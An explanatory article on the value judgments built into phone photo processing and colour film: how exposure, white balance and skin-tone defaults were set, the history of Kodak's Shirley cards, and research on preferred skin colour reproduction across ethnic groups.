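# Value judgments built into automatic photo enhancement

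## What does software decide about a photo before anyone sees it?

Automatic photo enhancement is any change software makes to improve a picture without the user specifically asking for it. Phones, photo apps and video platforms all do it. On phones, it is part of computational photography, in which software calculates a photo from one or more sensor readings and so decides much of how it looks. Before someone takes a portrait with the standard camera app, engineers have already chosen how bright to make the face, what colour to give the skin and how much of its texture to keep.

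In photo enhancement, a default is what the software does when the user has chosen nothing, including behaviour that has no setting. A value judgment is a choice between technically workable renderings, based on an idea of how a person or scene ought to look. Some camera steps involve hardly any value judgment. For example, a sensor cell that receives no light should read zero but in practice reads slightly more, so software subtracts the error. Deciding how bright to make a face does require a value judgment, because measuring the light cannot determine how bright the face should look.

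Phone makers' software makes different choices about how a portrait should look. ABC7 News' *Image equity*, a 2021 television comparison of three phones, found the Samsung Galaxy S21's portraits slightly softer and bluer, and the iPhone 13 Pro's slightly darker with deeper shadows. The two people in the pictures preferred the Google Pixel 6. In *Which phone has the best portrait camera mode?*, Triggs (2026) found the same three makers still far apart on how to get natural skin tones and flattering features. Levoy and Kainz (2025), introducing an experimental Adobe camera app in *Project Indigo*, nevertheless describe a common "smartphone look" that is bright, saturated, and strongly smoothed and sharpened, with image-recognition software making faces lighter and skin smoother. They attribute this look partly to consumer preference and partly to small screens, on which such pictures are easier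 to read.

### Why the sensor reading is not a neutral picture

Saving exactly what the sensor recorded would not avoid these decisions. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how phone cameras work, explains why. Each cell of the sensor sits under one red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring cells, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished photo are estimates. The filters do not match the sensitivities of the eye, and they vary between sensor models, so the same face gives different readings on different phones. Less light reaches the corners of the sensor than the centre. Each cell's raw reading can take one of 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels, but the final image usually allows only 256 or 1,024.

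A camera sensor's reading looks like a dark, tinted mosaic when shown on a screen without correction. Levoy and Kainz point out that a recognisable image needs at least white balance, colour correction and demosaicing, although some camera apps advertise "zero-process" photos.

Even minimal processing affects how people look in a photo. Levoy and Kainz give the example of a couple indoors, in front of a window with a sunlit cliff behind it. If the software keeps the true ratios of brightness, the cliff comes out nearly white and the faces nearly black. If it brightens the shadows, the faces become visible, but the highlights on the man's jeans look as bright as the sunlit grass outside, which they weren't in the real scene. Neither version is neutral. In Levoy and Kainz's experience, photographers who ask for zero processing actually want a more natural look, closer to that of a large camera,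 which is also a look someone designed.

### One portrait from sensor to file

Few makers publish their whole process, but Google did for HDR+, the system behind the default camera of several Nexus phones. *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras* (Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues, 2016) describes it from shutter press to saved file. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Afifi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Samsung, still follows this outline, with a fixed sequence of noise removal, colour correction, brightness, tone, colour and detail, although small neural networks now set the values at most stages.

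The software detects faces early because later steps treat them differently. When HDR+ calculates exposure, it gives extra weight to any region where it has found a face. If it misses a face, the wall or window behind it counts for more, and the person may come out as a silhouette. Developers choose which faces to train the detector on and how much weight a face should get. In *Image equity*, Google's announcement of its Real Tone camera changes, Koenigsberger (2021) wrote that the company had greatly diversified the pictures that train its detector.

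Next comes auto exposure, the software's choice of how bright the picture, or a face in it, should be. In the simplest method, which lecture slides from Hacettepe University describe, the camera averages the brightness of the scene and places that average in the middle of the sensor's range. By convention the middle is a grey surface that reflects 18% of the light. Suppose a meter renders everything at 18% and a face fills the frame:

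- A face that reflects 9% of the light comes out twice as bright as it should, a change of one stop (a stop is a factor of two).
- A face that reflects 36% comes out half as bright as it should, one stop darker.

The two faces look equally bright in the photos, although the second was four times as bright as the first in real life. The meter worked correctly both times. The error comes from the assumption built into it that whatever it points at should be mid-grey.

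HDR+ replaces this rule with examples. Google's team collected about 4,500 scenes over several years and tuned each by hand to look as natural as possible. The phone compares the preview image with that collection, finds the closest scenes and blends their settings. It considers only scenes within a factor of eight of the current scene's brightness, so that a night scene does not end up looking like day. The people who did the tuning therefore set the standard for a well-exposed face. Hasinoff and colleagues show one picture in which their system exposed for a face and the room around it and lost the detail in the bright doorways behind, where a landscape photographer might have preferred to keep the doorways and let the face go dark.

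A phone lens is small and gathers little light, so the raw image is noisy. To reduce the noise, the phone takes several frames and averages them. Noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so nine frames cut it to a third. But people move between frames, so blending them too much turns a moving head into a blur or a ghost, and blending them too little leaves the noise. *Handheld Mobile Photography in Very Low Light* (Liba, Murthy and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind Google's Night Sight mode, describes a method that blends moving regions less than still ones and smooths them more to reduce the remaining noise. In one of the paper's examples, this reasonable way of avoiding blur has the unintended effect of softening a moving person's face and hand but not the still background.

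Auto white balance is the software's estimate of the colour of the light, which it then uses to correct all colours in the picture. *Grey-world* is the classic textbook rule. It assumes that the colours of any scene average out to grey, and it scales the red, green and blue channels until their averages match. Take a frame filled with skin whose mean linear RGB value is (180, 130, 100). The mean of the three numbers is about 136.7, which gives these gains:

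- red: 136.7 / 180 ≈ 0.76
- green: 136.7 / 130 ≈ 1.05
- blue: 136.7 / 100 ≈ 1.37

The rule turns the average skin colour into a plain grey, RGB (136.7, 136.7, 136.7), because it corrects for the skin's colour as if it came from the lamp.

Modern systems are much better than this, but they can still confuse reddish skin with reddish light. A perfectly neutral correction can also look wrong, for instance when it removes the glow from a sunset or a nightclub. Liba and colleagues therefore collected 5,000 images, had professional photographers mark the "most aesthetically preferable" white balance for each, and trained their system on those choices instead of the measured colour of the light. In such a system, the photographers' taste decides whether a candlelit face stays golden or turns pale. Liba and colleagues judged that the earlier pipeline had made a face in very dim light too orange.

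The noise that remains after merging goes to a noise reduction filter, which averages each pixel with others that resemble it. Pores, fine lines and stubble look a lot like noise to such a filter. A strong setting leaves the face blurred, a weak one leaves it speckled, and Delbracio and colleagues note that camera makers can tune the strength "to taste". (Deliberate skin smoothing uses related filters for a cosmetic purpose.)

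Tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into what a screen can show, often by lifting shadows and lowering highlights. Afifi and colleagues use this curve, where x is the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 1:

T(x) = x^a / (x^a + (c(1 − x))^b)

A network sets a, b and c for each picture. With all three at 1, the output equals the input. Lowering c to 0.5 raises a face at 0.09 to about 0.17, but a window at 0.90 only to about 0.95. The window goes from ten times as bright as the face to less than six times. A stronger curve would show more of the face but flatten the picture further, removing some of the shadow that gives a face its shape. Hasinoff and colleagues capped the compression at a factor of eight to avoid a "cartoony" result, and found that only 4% of some 26,000 test scenes needed more.

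Most cameras then adjust particular colours. HDR+ shifts bluish cyans and purples towards light blue and strengthens blues and greens, so that skies and plants look more appealing. According to Delbracio and colleagues, some cameras apply a separate adjustment to skin tones, and expert tuners known as "golden eyes" often set the colour tables by hand.

The usual method of sharpening subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original and adds part of the difference back:

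sharpened = original + κ × (original − blurred copy)

If a wrinkle is 0.05 darker than the skin around it and the sharpening strength, κ, is 0.5, sharpening increases the difference to 0.075. A higher κ makes eyelashes crisper but also makes the face look older. Engineers set κ by trial because no measure of sharpness fully matches what viewers see as sharp.

Finally, the phone compresses the result and saves it, typically as a JPEG. Unless the app also kept a raw file, the other possible versions are mostly gone. A system by Afifi and colleagues shows how varied those versions could have been. It renders the same sensor data, stored in one raw file, in several picture styles by loading a different set of trained numbers for the finishing stages.

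### How to measure a change of colour

Engineers usually describe such changes in CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976 to follow human perception. It has three axes. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The colour difference ΔE is the straight-line distance between two colours:

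ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

A difference of one or two units is hard to see even side by side. Newer versions of the formula use the same idea but weight the terms to match perception more closely.

Both worked examples look worse in these units. The faces that reflect 9% and 36% of the light have L* values of about 36 and 67, and the meter moves both to about 50, removing a difference of about 30 units. In the grey-world case, if the RGB values are on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the skin starts at roughly L* 79, a* 7 and b* 15 and ends at L* 78 with a* and b* at zero. That is a ΔE of about 16, nearly all of it in colour rather than lightness.

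ΔE measures the size of a color change but not its direction. This matters for portraits because a camera that lightens every face by ten units scores the same as one that darkens every face by ten.

### Skin tone scales and their limits

To test whether a camera treats people differently by skin colour, testers need a way to group skin colours. The most common is the Fitzpatrick scale. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) traces it to a dermatologist's classification of how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The scale began with four types for white skin and later grew to six, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. These criteria describe many Asian, Arab and African American people poorly. The types are also loosely defined, so people misclassify themselves and others, and an annotator's own background affects the label. The newer Monk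 Skin Tone scale has ten tones and aims to represent more communities, but it still ranks skin only from light to dark.

A calculated alternative is the individual typology angle, which takes L* and b* from a measured colour:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

This removes the annotator, but it leaves out redness altogether, and its inventors developed it for white skin too.

Thong and colleagues argue for describing skin color with two numbers, lightness L* and the hue angle h* = arctan(b*/a*), which runs from red at 0° to yellow at 90°. Two people with equally light skin can differ clearly in hue. Both numbers also change with age, as Asian skin tends to grow darker and yellower, and white skin darker and redder. They measured two widely used collections of face photos, counting skin as light above L* 60 and as yellow above 55°.

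| Share of images | CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 photos) | FFHQ (70,000 photos) |
|---|---|---|
| Light, red | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light, yellow | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark, red | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark, yellow | 6.3% | 4.7% |

A third of the faces in the FFHQ dataset have dark skin, but only about one in seven of those has yellowish skin, which a check of lightness alone would not reveal. A camera team that tested on such a dataset could get dark reddish skin right and never notice a fault with dark yellowish skin.

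The grey-world example also shows that measuring lightness isn't enough, since lightness would barely change as the face turned grey. Hue isn't enough either. If software halves both a* and b*, their ratio stays the same and so does the hue angle, but the skin looks drained. To detect that change, a tester also needs to measure chroma, the distance of a colour from grey.

All these numbers, when taken from a photo, measure apparent skin colour, which depends partly on the lighting and the camera. If a phone lightens faces, its test subjects will be rated as lighter than they are. Measuring the phone's effect therefore requires a reference from outside the photo, such as a spectrophotometer reading of the skin.

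### Three kinds of default

Users can change some defaults. The Camera Looks feature on Google's Pixel 11 phones offers styles called Natural, Editorial, Velvet, Classic, Digi, Black Tie and Minimal, according to Bhutani (2026) in *I tested the iPhone 18 Pro’s and Pixel 11 Pro’s photo styles*. Minimal turns the AI processing well down, as Griessel (2026) explains in *How To Keep The Pixel 11 From Overprocessing Your Photos*. On the iPhone 18 Pro, users can adjust texture and glow, and can undo a style after taking the picture. But these settings help only users who find them, and Bhatia (2026), in *Google is hiding a helpful Camera Looks shortcut on the Pixel 11*, complains that switching looks takes more digging than it should until the user adds a shortcut.

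Other defaults have no setting that users can change. Hasinoff and colleagues made it a principle of HDR+ that the method be "parameter-free and fully automatic", and they report that its users did not know the phone was combining several frames. Such defaults can later become settings. Bhutani (2026), in *Camera Looks may finally fix the biggest sin of Google Pixel cameras*, describes years of Pixel photos with artificially lifted shadows and too much sharpening, and welcomes Camera Looks because it gives users some control over that look.

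The remaining kind is an unintended side effect. Koenigsberger reports that stray light in the lens tended to wash out darker skin more than lighter skin, and he acknowledges that Google had struggled with cameras that over-brightened skin or drained its colour. In HDR+, white balance began to fail in very low light and left a colour cast. Developers still make value judgments about these faults when they choose whose faces to test and which faults are bad enough to delay a release.

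A face may come out too light because of a style the user never changed, a fixed exposure target, or a detector that missed the face. The saved photo looks the same in each case, so it can be impossible to tell from the photo alone which was the cause.

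## How did light skin become the reference for colour film?

When a face came out too dark in a print from colour film, the cause could be the film, the photo lab's printer, or the way the photographer had lit and exposed the shot. Labs used a reference photo of a model, called a Shirley card, to help set their printers, and for decades the models were white women. The card was only one part of a system built around light skin, though popular accounts often blame it for most bad photos of darker-skinned people.

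### How a lab used the card

Colour printers need calibration because lamps, films, papers and chemicals all vary. As Levy (1972) explains in *Color Printing Method*, a US government patent, even two batches from one manufacturer can differ. Kodak therefore sent labs a print that it had made itself, together with negatives of the same shot. Bob Shanebrook, a former Kodak engineer who posts as laser in *NPR story on Kodak Shirley Negatives*, recalls that each set held normal, overexposed and underexposed negatives, with a matching print for each. In outline, the lab then did the following:

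1. Staff printed the reference negative on their own machine and paper.
2. They compared the result with Kodak's print.
3. If their print looked too yellow, they put more yellow filter in front of the lamp, which held back the blue light that forms yellow dye. They corrected a magenta cast with a magenta filter.
4. When the two prints matched, they noted the settings and used them as the starting point for customers' film.

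In an example from a US Navy photography course reproduced on DOFMaster, a reference negative prints well with 40 units of magenta filter, 60 of yellow and 10 seconds of light, and a similar negative might need 10 more units of magenta and 11 seconds. Levy estimated that an experienced operator needed about four trial prints to get the colour right, and a beginner 15 to 20. Lab workers also used the model's face to check everything else. "If Shirley looked good, everything else was OK," a technician at a Hollywood lab recalls in NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014).

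Some labs matched by instrument instead of by eye. A colour analyser measures how much red, green and blue light passes through one spot on the reference negative, such as a grey card or a patch of skin. The operator then changes the filters until the same kind of spot on a customer's negative gives the same readings. Levy objected to using skin for this, because it makes every later face print like the reference face, whatever its real colour, and distorts the colours around it. The Navy course gives the same warning, and its exam describes portraits of four sailors with distinctly different skin tones who all looked alike in print. When the reference face is lighter, this mistake makes a dark face print too light, so it cannot explain most complaints about Kodak prints, which were that dark faces came out too dark.

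### A "normal" that customers never saw

Many Shirley cards carried the word "normal". Most later accounts rely on research by Lorna Roth, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal. In Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), she asks whether "normal" should apply to a set of women who represented so few skin tones.

The label probably had a narrower meaning at first. Shanebrook's "normal" negative was the correctly exposed one. Kodak's instructions for a later printing paper tell labs to mark their reference prints "Normal", "Under" and "Over". A US Army course, *Standard Negative and Color Printing*, calls a properly exposed reference an "average, normal color negative". The term remained in use after the cards were gone, and Kodak Alaris' *KODAK PROFESSIONAL ENDURA Premier Paper* (2017) still tells labs to run "normal and slope printer control negatives".

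White skin was the only skin on the Shirley card, so lab staff could use it to spot errors only in how white skin printed. A printer could pass the check every morning and still print brown skin badly. Customers got their prints back without seeing the card or the printer's settings. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards* reports that most one-hour labs put speed first and did not readjust the printer for darker skin. Everard Williams Jr., who worked in one in the 1980s, remembers that its customers were "everybody". The card's settings were a default, like a phone's exposure target, but a phone shows its user the result in time to take another picture.

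### School photos, chocolate and furniture

The card for independent labs resulted from an antitrust settlement. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division, told NPR that Kodak agreed in 1954 to stop including processing in the price of its film. Other firms could now print Kodak film, so Kodak developed a small printer for them, the S5, and sent reference prints and negatives with it. The model in the prints was Shirley Page, who posed for Kodak's product tests, and her successors were also called Shirley.

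Complaints began in the same decade. According to Roth, Kodak had a contract for school graduation photos in Rochester, New York, where it was based. When dark-skinned and light-skinned children appeared in the same picture, the darker faces lost their contours and the lighter ones came out overexposed. Parents complained, and Kodak discussed the problem but did not change the film.

Kodak executives told Roth that two big professional accounts led to the change in the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company could not get advertising photos that showed the difference between dark, bittersweet and milk chocolate, and furniture makers could not show the stains and grains of different woods. Kodak also wanted to compete with Fuji in Japan. Earl Kage, who had managed Kodak's research studios, told Roth that as far as he knew nobody had treated Black skin as a serious problem at the time. All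 this rests on what executives remembered decades later, but there is some evidence from the period on how Kodak tuned its film. In Business Screen (1967), Kodak describes how Kage shot test scenes of a "pretty girl" on a sofa, after which its researchers might alter the dyes or the processing.

Two films with a wider range followed. In the early 1980s, Kodak aimed Vericolor III at wedding photographers, who had to fit a white gown and a black tuxedo into one picture. In 1997, Richard Wien, who managed the research lab, said the consumer film Gold Max could photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects that this was a coded way of recommending it for dark skin. Kodak then produced reference cards showing Black, white and Asian women, although Roth notes that all three had rather pale complexions. The cards spread slowly, probably because labs were used to the old ones.

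Several of these dates differ among later accounts, including *Darkroom Material*, Cho's essay on race and colour printing, and *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data* (Borek, Limbocker and Monk, 2026).

| | Roth in 2016 | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First Shirley card | 1940s | Mid-1950s (NPR) |
| Gold Max film | 1990s | Late 1970s (Cho) |
| First multiracial card | 1996 | 1995 (Borek and colleagues) |

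The mid-1950s is the better date for the card sent to independent labs, because DeMoulin oversaw the work and there was little need for it before 1954. Kodak may still have used a similar card internally in the 1940s. Roth's date for Gold Max is more credible because she quotes the manager responsible. However, Borek and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Roth for 1995, so these sources support nothing more precise than "mid-1990s".

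Kodak's tests included darker skin well before its cards did. Jim Lyon, who joined the company in the 1970s, told NPR that he soon began using Black models heavily in film tests. In *Kodak's Shirley*, a forum thread started by David Brown, another former employee recalls test sets with a freckled redhead, a central European brunette, an African American woman and Asian subjects.

### Film, printer or photographer?

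Film can record only a limited range of brightness, and dark skin in shadow lies near the bottom of that range. The two faces in the exposure example reflect 9% and 36% of the light. If the shaded side of each face is a quarter as bright as the lit side, the shaded sides are as bright as surfaces that reflect about 2% and 9%. In a reference film for cinema labs, Kodak (1992) used a patch that reflects 2.5% of the light to represent black in a typical scene. The shaded side of the darker face would print as black or nearly black, while the lighter face would keep its detail.

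The school photos help separate this cause from the others. Roth reports that pictures of one child at a time came out much better because the photographer could compensate for each face. No single exposure suited a group with different skin tones, so group photos needed film with a wider range.

Calibrating the printer could not supply that range. A printer setting changes the whole picture, so it cannot lighten one child without lightening the child in the next seat. It also cannot restore detail that the negative never recorded. An owner of a Kodak lab complained to Roth in 1995 that dark skin looked muddy or ashen at every setting he tried. With a darker model on the card, he would have seen the fault sooner, but he might still have been unable to fix it. Not every lab set its printers by skin tone. Cinema labs measured a grey patch on Kodak's reference film, though the model on the same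 film had a "fair Caucasian fleshtone".

Many automatic printers averaged each negative to grey, much like the grey-world rule. According to the Navy course, this makes a mostly red subject print too cyan. *Apparatus for automatically printing color photographs*, a 1978 patent, states that about 70% of prints made by such averaging were satisfactory. It proposed using detected skin colour to control exposure, similar to the later face-weighted exposure in phones.

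Photographers' habits added another error. Ibarionex Perello, now a photographer, described his 1970s school picture day in Los Angeles to 99% Invisible. He thinks the photographer took one light reading and used it for every child, and the darker children came out much darker than they were. Film engineers knew that skin varied. *Color and Reflectance of Human Flesh* (1953) measured people of different complexions to find how to set exposure from a reading of the face. A later Kodak data sheet for Portra film recommended a grey card instead, because of the "extreme range in skin color".

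Skilled photographers such as Gordon Parks made fine pictures of Black subjects on the same film, but it took extra work and money. The photographer Syreeta McFadden, whom Roth quotes, lists careful lighting, costlier lenses and faster professional film. Adding light alone was not enough. Ava Berkofsky, a cinematographer on the television series *Insecure*, criticises the flat, overlit look of some 1990s comedies with Black casts. She instead bounced light off white fabric to give skin a glow.

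### Did Kodak simply serve its main market?

Kodak had a reasonable defence. Roth herself told NPR that most people who bought cameras in the 1950s were white. Film had a limited range, so film that did better on dark skin might do worse on light skin. Kodak's own engineers described this trade-off in a patent filed in 1998 (Patton, Fredlund and Buhr 2002). They write that makers design film, paper and printer set-ups to please most people in a target population, and that a system designed for white customers can lose the features of a dark face, while one designed for dark skin would not give the best results for light skin. Selling both systems would cost more in marketing and stock, and might confuse customers.

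Staff at Kodak and at television networks in several countries also told Roth that they had designed film and cameras on scientific grounds, without regard to race or culture. She answers that the chemistry also reflected cultural choices. In her 2009 paper, which Priceonomics quotes, she argues that manufacturers could have made film more sensitive to yellow, brown and reddish skin from the start if they had recognised the need. She thinks the designers had little awareness of the assumptions in their work, and she does not accuse them of racism.

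The chocolate episode is good evidence for Roth's view that physics did not fix the film's range, since Kodak widened it when advertisers complained. It is weaker evidence against the market defence, because Kodak was again responding to valuable customers. The problem with that defence is that Black families bought film too, and Kodak heard from Black parents years before it acted. Most other customers could hardly complain about a setting they did not know existed. McFadden, for example, thought for a while that she could not get a decent picture of herself.

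Electronic processing later weakened the cost argument as well. In the early 1990s, Philips built a prototype television camera with separate stored settings for darker and lighter skin. Patton and colleagues proposed scanning a negative, finding the skin-coloured areas and adjusting only those. A customer could choose the adjustment by ticking a box on the order form, or the lab could apply it automatically.

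### What digital cameras inherited

Digital photography made the Shirley card unnecessary, but engineers still needed reference colours. Their most widely used chart, the ColorChecker, dates from 1976 and has 24 patches, two of which represent skin. *ISO TC42 process for the selection of representative skin tones*, by Wueller, Parulski and Hofmann-Sievert, explains that the chart's designers believed all human skin has a similar spectrum, shaped by melanin and haemoglobin, so a medium light and a medium dark patch would test that spectrum at two levels of exposure.

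This choice spread into international standards. Wueller and colleagues, who belong to a working group on the problem, found that four image-capture standards typically use only those two patches. Of four print standards, one uses the same pair, two add a darker brown, and one has six light browns and no dark one. More patches do help. In *Performance of the 14 skin-colored patches in accurately estimating human skin color*, Choi, Choi and Suk (2017) got significantly smaller errors with 14 skin patches than with two other sets, although the average ΔE was still 8.58.

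Flat patches also cannot test a camera that reacts to faces. Borek (2025), in *Improving Image Equity*, placed a ColorChecker in front of a webcam, alone or beside a mannequin. The chart's average colour error was 9.2 when it was alone, 5.9 beside a light-skinned mannequin and 18.4 beside a dark-skinned one. In the last case, the camera brightened the whole picture to expose the dark face well, which overexposed the chart. An engineer who looked only at the patches would have counted a correct exposure of the face as a failure.

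Borek therefore printed ten AI-generated faces matched to the Monk scale. They came out brighter and more yellow-green than real skin, so she lowered their lightness and added red. Wueller and colleagues had similar doubts about the scale and decided not to use it in their standards. Its three lightest tones have an L* above 90, lighter than most photo paper, and its colours lack the red that blood gives to skin. The scale's designers meant it for machine learning and screen display. Cheng (2024), in *Monastic Color Reproduction*, found that a consumer inkjet printer and glossy paper can reproduce the scale accurately, but a print that matches the scale may not match real skin.

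In their 2026 study, Borek and colleagues started from real people instead. They photographed ten participants, chosen to span the Monk scale, under 12 kinds of lighting, then photographed a life-size print of each face in the same scenes. Most colour differences between person and print were below 5 on a newer version of ΔE, a level the researchers treat as acceptable, and on two phones all of them were. But in the finished pictures from a standard camera, the three darkest tones had larger errors under most lighting. In one overexposed shot, a patch at the edge of a dark face differed by 11.7, because the printer could not produce a colour both dark and saturated enough and the matt paper scattered light. Borek and colleagues recommend using the prints under even lighting and moderate exposure, and doing final tests on real people.

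## Do phones aim for accurate skin colour or preferred skin colour?

Phone makers seem to aim partly for accurate skin colour and partly for preferred skin colour, but they rarely publish their targets. Tests on real people can show how far a camera's colours are from measured skin, but a maker may not want the smallest possible error. Experiments since the 1950s have found that people tend to prefer photos in which skin looks somewhat different from how it looks in life. Rendering colours as viewers like to see them, rather than as measured, is called preferred reproduction.

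Accuracy can also mean more than one thing. *Preferred Skin Colour Reproduction* (Zeng, 2011), a thesis supported by Zeng's employer, Hewlett-Packard (HP), summarises the colour scientist Hunt's list of possible aims. Colorimetric reproduction gives the photo the same measured colours as the subject, relative to white. Equivalent reproduction makes the photo look the same as the subject did, even if the measurements differ. Preferred reproduction departs from the subject's appearance to please the viewer.

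Extra saturation can make a photo look more like the original scene, as well as more flattering. Surfaces look more colourful in brighter light, and most screens are dimmer than a daylight scene. A photo that reproduces the measured colours exactly can therefore look dull, and software has to add some saturation to restore the original appearance. The saved file contains only the combined result, so measuring it cannot separate this correction from a boost meant to please.

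### Memory colour

Viewers rarely have the subject beside them when they judge a photo, so they compare the photo with what they remember. A memory colour is the typical colour that people associate with a familiar object. The usual examples are skin, grass and blue sky. *A study of preferred and natural memory colours across different ethnic groups* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the physiologist Hering in the late 19th century.

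Zeng reviews the early experiments on skin colour. In 1951, MacAdam made many prints of one portrait of a young white woman, each with a slightly different colour balance, and asked judges to accept or reject them. The skin colour in the most popular print, which 83% accepted, differed noticeably from the measured colour of her forehead. Bartleson later showed 50 people 931 colour chips and asked which best matched flesh, grass, brick and other familiar things. They remembered flesh as yellower than it really is. In 1962, Bartleson and Bray found that the skin colour people preferred in prints was closer to this remembered colour than to the average colour of real skin.

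Memory does not explain every preference. Bartleson and Bray's observers preferred sky and grass in roughly their natural hues, even though they remembered them differently. In a 2006 video study by Koh and colleagues, which Zeng also reviews, viewers preferred more saturated colours than the ones they rated most natural. MacAdam tested only white skin, and so did Bartleson and Bray, like the labs that calibrated their printers with Shirley cards.

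### How a laboratory finds a preferred skin colour

Zeng's main experiments recoloured the same face several times and collected choices:

1. Software found the skin in a photo by its colour, using an ellipse in the a*b* plane fitted to skin from about 2,500 photos.
2. It shifted the skin towards each of nine target colours and left the lightness and the background alone.
3. Observers saw two versions side by side and picked the one whose skin they preferred. Nine versions make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs.
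4. Zeng converted the choices into a score, Z, for each version. A positive score meant that observers liked it more than the average version.
5. He averaged the skin colours of the versions with positive scores, giving more weight to higher scores, and fitted an ellipse to show how far preferences spread.

The average for one axis is:

preferred a* = Σ(Z × a*) / ΣZ

If three versions with a* values of 20, 22 and 24 score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the preferred a* is the weighted average, 21.4. Zeng had first tried faster methods. One let observers adjust a single picture with sliders, but they had to remember the earlier versions, and their answers did not converge. Another showed all nine versions on the screen at once, but observers' choices were hard to repeat.

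In the first full experiment, 19 HP employees, most of them white, made 8,208 choices among versions of 12 portraits. They preferred skin with an a* of about 21 and a b* of about 24, with little difference between portraits of light-skinned and dark-skinned people. Zeng also fitted an ellipsoid to measured skin colours, and its centre was at a* 14 and b* 17. The preferred colour has almost the same hue as that centre but a higher chroma, about 32 compared with 22. Observers agreed more closely on hue than on chroma. The preferred colour for individual portraits differed from the average by a ΔE of up to 6.

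Newer experiments also vary lightness. Cao and colleagues studied 24 objects, such as strawberries and the sky. They placed eight colours on each of two ellipses in each of three CIELAB planes, which gave 49 versions including the original. Observers marked each version "like" or "dislike" on a phone screen. The researchers then fitted an ellipsoid around the colours that at least half the observers liked and took its centre as the preferred colour.

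An engineer can apply such a result by writing software that shifts skin colours towards the preferred centre, as Zeng did. This improved preference scores in his tests, but an early version also made some people's teeth yellower because it identified skin by colour alone. Shifting everyone towards one point also makes people look more alike. For example, if two people's skin measures (12, 16) and (18, 22) in a* and b*, the difference is about 8.5, and moving each colour halfway to (21, 24) reduces it to about 4.2. The target is also the average preference of one group, which the people being photographed may not share.

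### Do different groups prefer the same skin colour?

Often they nearly do, at least for hue and saturation. Zeng and Luo (2011), in *Preferred Skin Colours of Africans, Caucasians, and Orientals*, compared three groups of observers so that makers could tune products by region. Zeng's thesis gives the preferred colours when each group judged a face from its own group:

| Face and observers | a* | b* | Chroma |
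|---|---|---|---|
| African face, 16 African observers | 21.4 | 24.1 | 32.2 |
| White face, 18 white observers | 21.2 | 24.8 | 32.6 |
| East Asian face, 21 East Asian observers | 19.9 | 22.8 | 30.3 |

All the differences were statistically significant but small. The largest, between white and East Asian observers, was a ΔE of about 2.4. East Asian observers preferred less saturated skin on all three faces, and African observers preferred the most saturated versions of the white and East Asian faces. However, the study used only one photo per group. Some of the favourite versions were at the edge of the range offered, so the real preferences may lie outside it.

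Zeng and Luo kept lightness fixed, so they could not have found a preference for lighter or darker skin. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2020) varied lightness as well in *Preferred skin reproduction centres for different skin groups*. They rendered ten faces in 49 colours each and showed them on phone screens to 90 people, 30 each from white, East Asian and South Asian groups. The three groups of observers preferred quite similar colours. The preferred colours for white, East Asian, South Asian and African faces were also very similar, except in lightness. These results therefore do not support cameras that bring all faces to the same brightness. The study included African faces but no African observers.

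Other research finds that some groups do favour lighter skin. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Different colour predictions of facial preference by Caucasian and Chinese observers*, used 80 unaltered photos of faces, half white and half Chinese, and analysed how observers rated faces of their own ethnicity. Chinese observers rated lighter faces as more attractive, healthier and younger, while white observers rated lighter faces as less healthy. Average skin colour played only a limited part in either group's ratings. The evenness of skin colour predicted white observers' ratings of attractiveness better than average colour did, as did the contrast of the lips and eyebrows with the skin for Chinese observers.

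These findings can all be true because the studies asked different questions. Peng and colleagues asked which version of a face looked better, whereas Lu and colleagues compared the attractiveness of different people. People with lighter skin may also differ from others in age, health or make-up, so Lu and colleagues' result does not mean that a woman with darker skin would like her own photo lightened. Lu and colleagues reasonably object that recolouring experiments can exaggerate the importance of colour and produce unrealistic skin. But cameras also recolour faces, which makes Peng and colleagues' results more relevant to phone defaults.

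Preference for light skin varies even among Chinese people. In Tan and Stephen's *Skin Color Preferences in a Malaysian Chinese Population* (2019), participants asked to make faces look as healthy as possible mainly made the skin yellower. Lu and colleagues report that Malaysian Chinese observers linked slightly darker skin with health. Even so, Zeng wrote in 2011 that many consumer printers and photo labs already used different colour preferences in different regions. A phone maker that lightened faces for all its Chinese customers would be relying on a finding from mainland China that may not hold for ethnic Chinese customers elsewhere.

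### What phones do with retouching switched off

Han and Kwak (2026), in *Image Quality Factors Influencing Selfie Preference*, tested phones directly, with funding from Samsung's mobile division. Twenty Koreans in their twenties, 13 women and 7 men, took selfies with four phones. One phone had both a "natural" and a "warm" mode, which made five camera modes. The researchers switched off night mode, skin-tone refinement, face contouring and smoothing, but left exposure and white balance on automatic. Each participant used every mode under three lights:

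- neutral office light (5000 K, 500 lux)
- mixed indoor light (4000 K, 500 lux)
- warm, dim light (2500 K, 200 lux)

Participants could retake each selfie until they were satisfied. They then viewed their own 15 pictures on a monitor in a dark room and rated each from 1 to 7 for overall preference and for ten descriptions such as "looks real" and "big contrast". Preference correlated most strongly with "looks like skin color", at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its correlation with "big contrast" was −0.35.

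Preference varied significantly with the light, averaging 4.74 under office light, 4.07 under warm light and 3.42 under mixed light. Han and Kwak attribute this to white balance. Under mixed light, the phones kept a white patch in the background neutral while the skin became more saturated, and participants disliked the result. Under warm light, the skin also became more saturated, but the white patch turned yellowish too, and the skin looked more natural.

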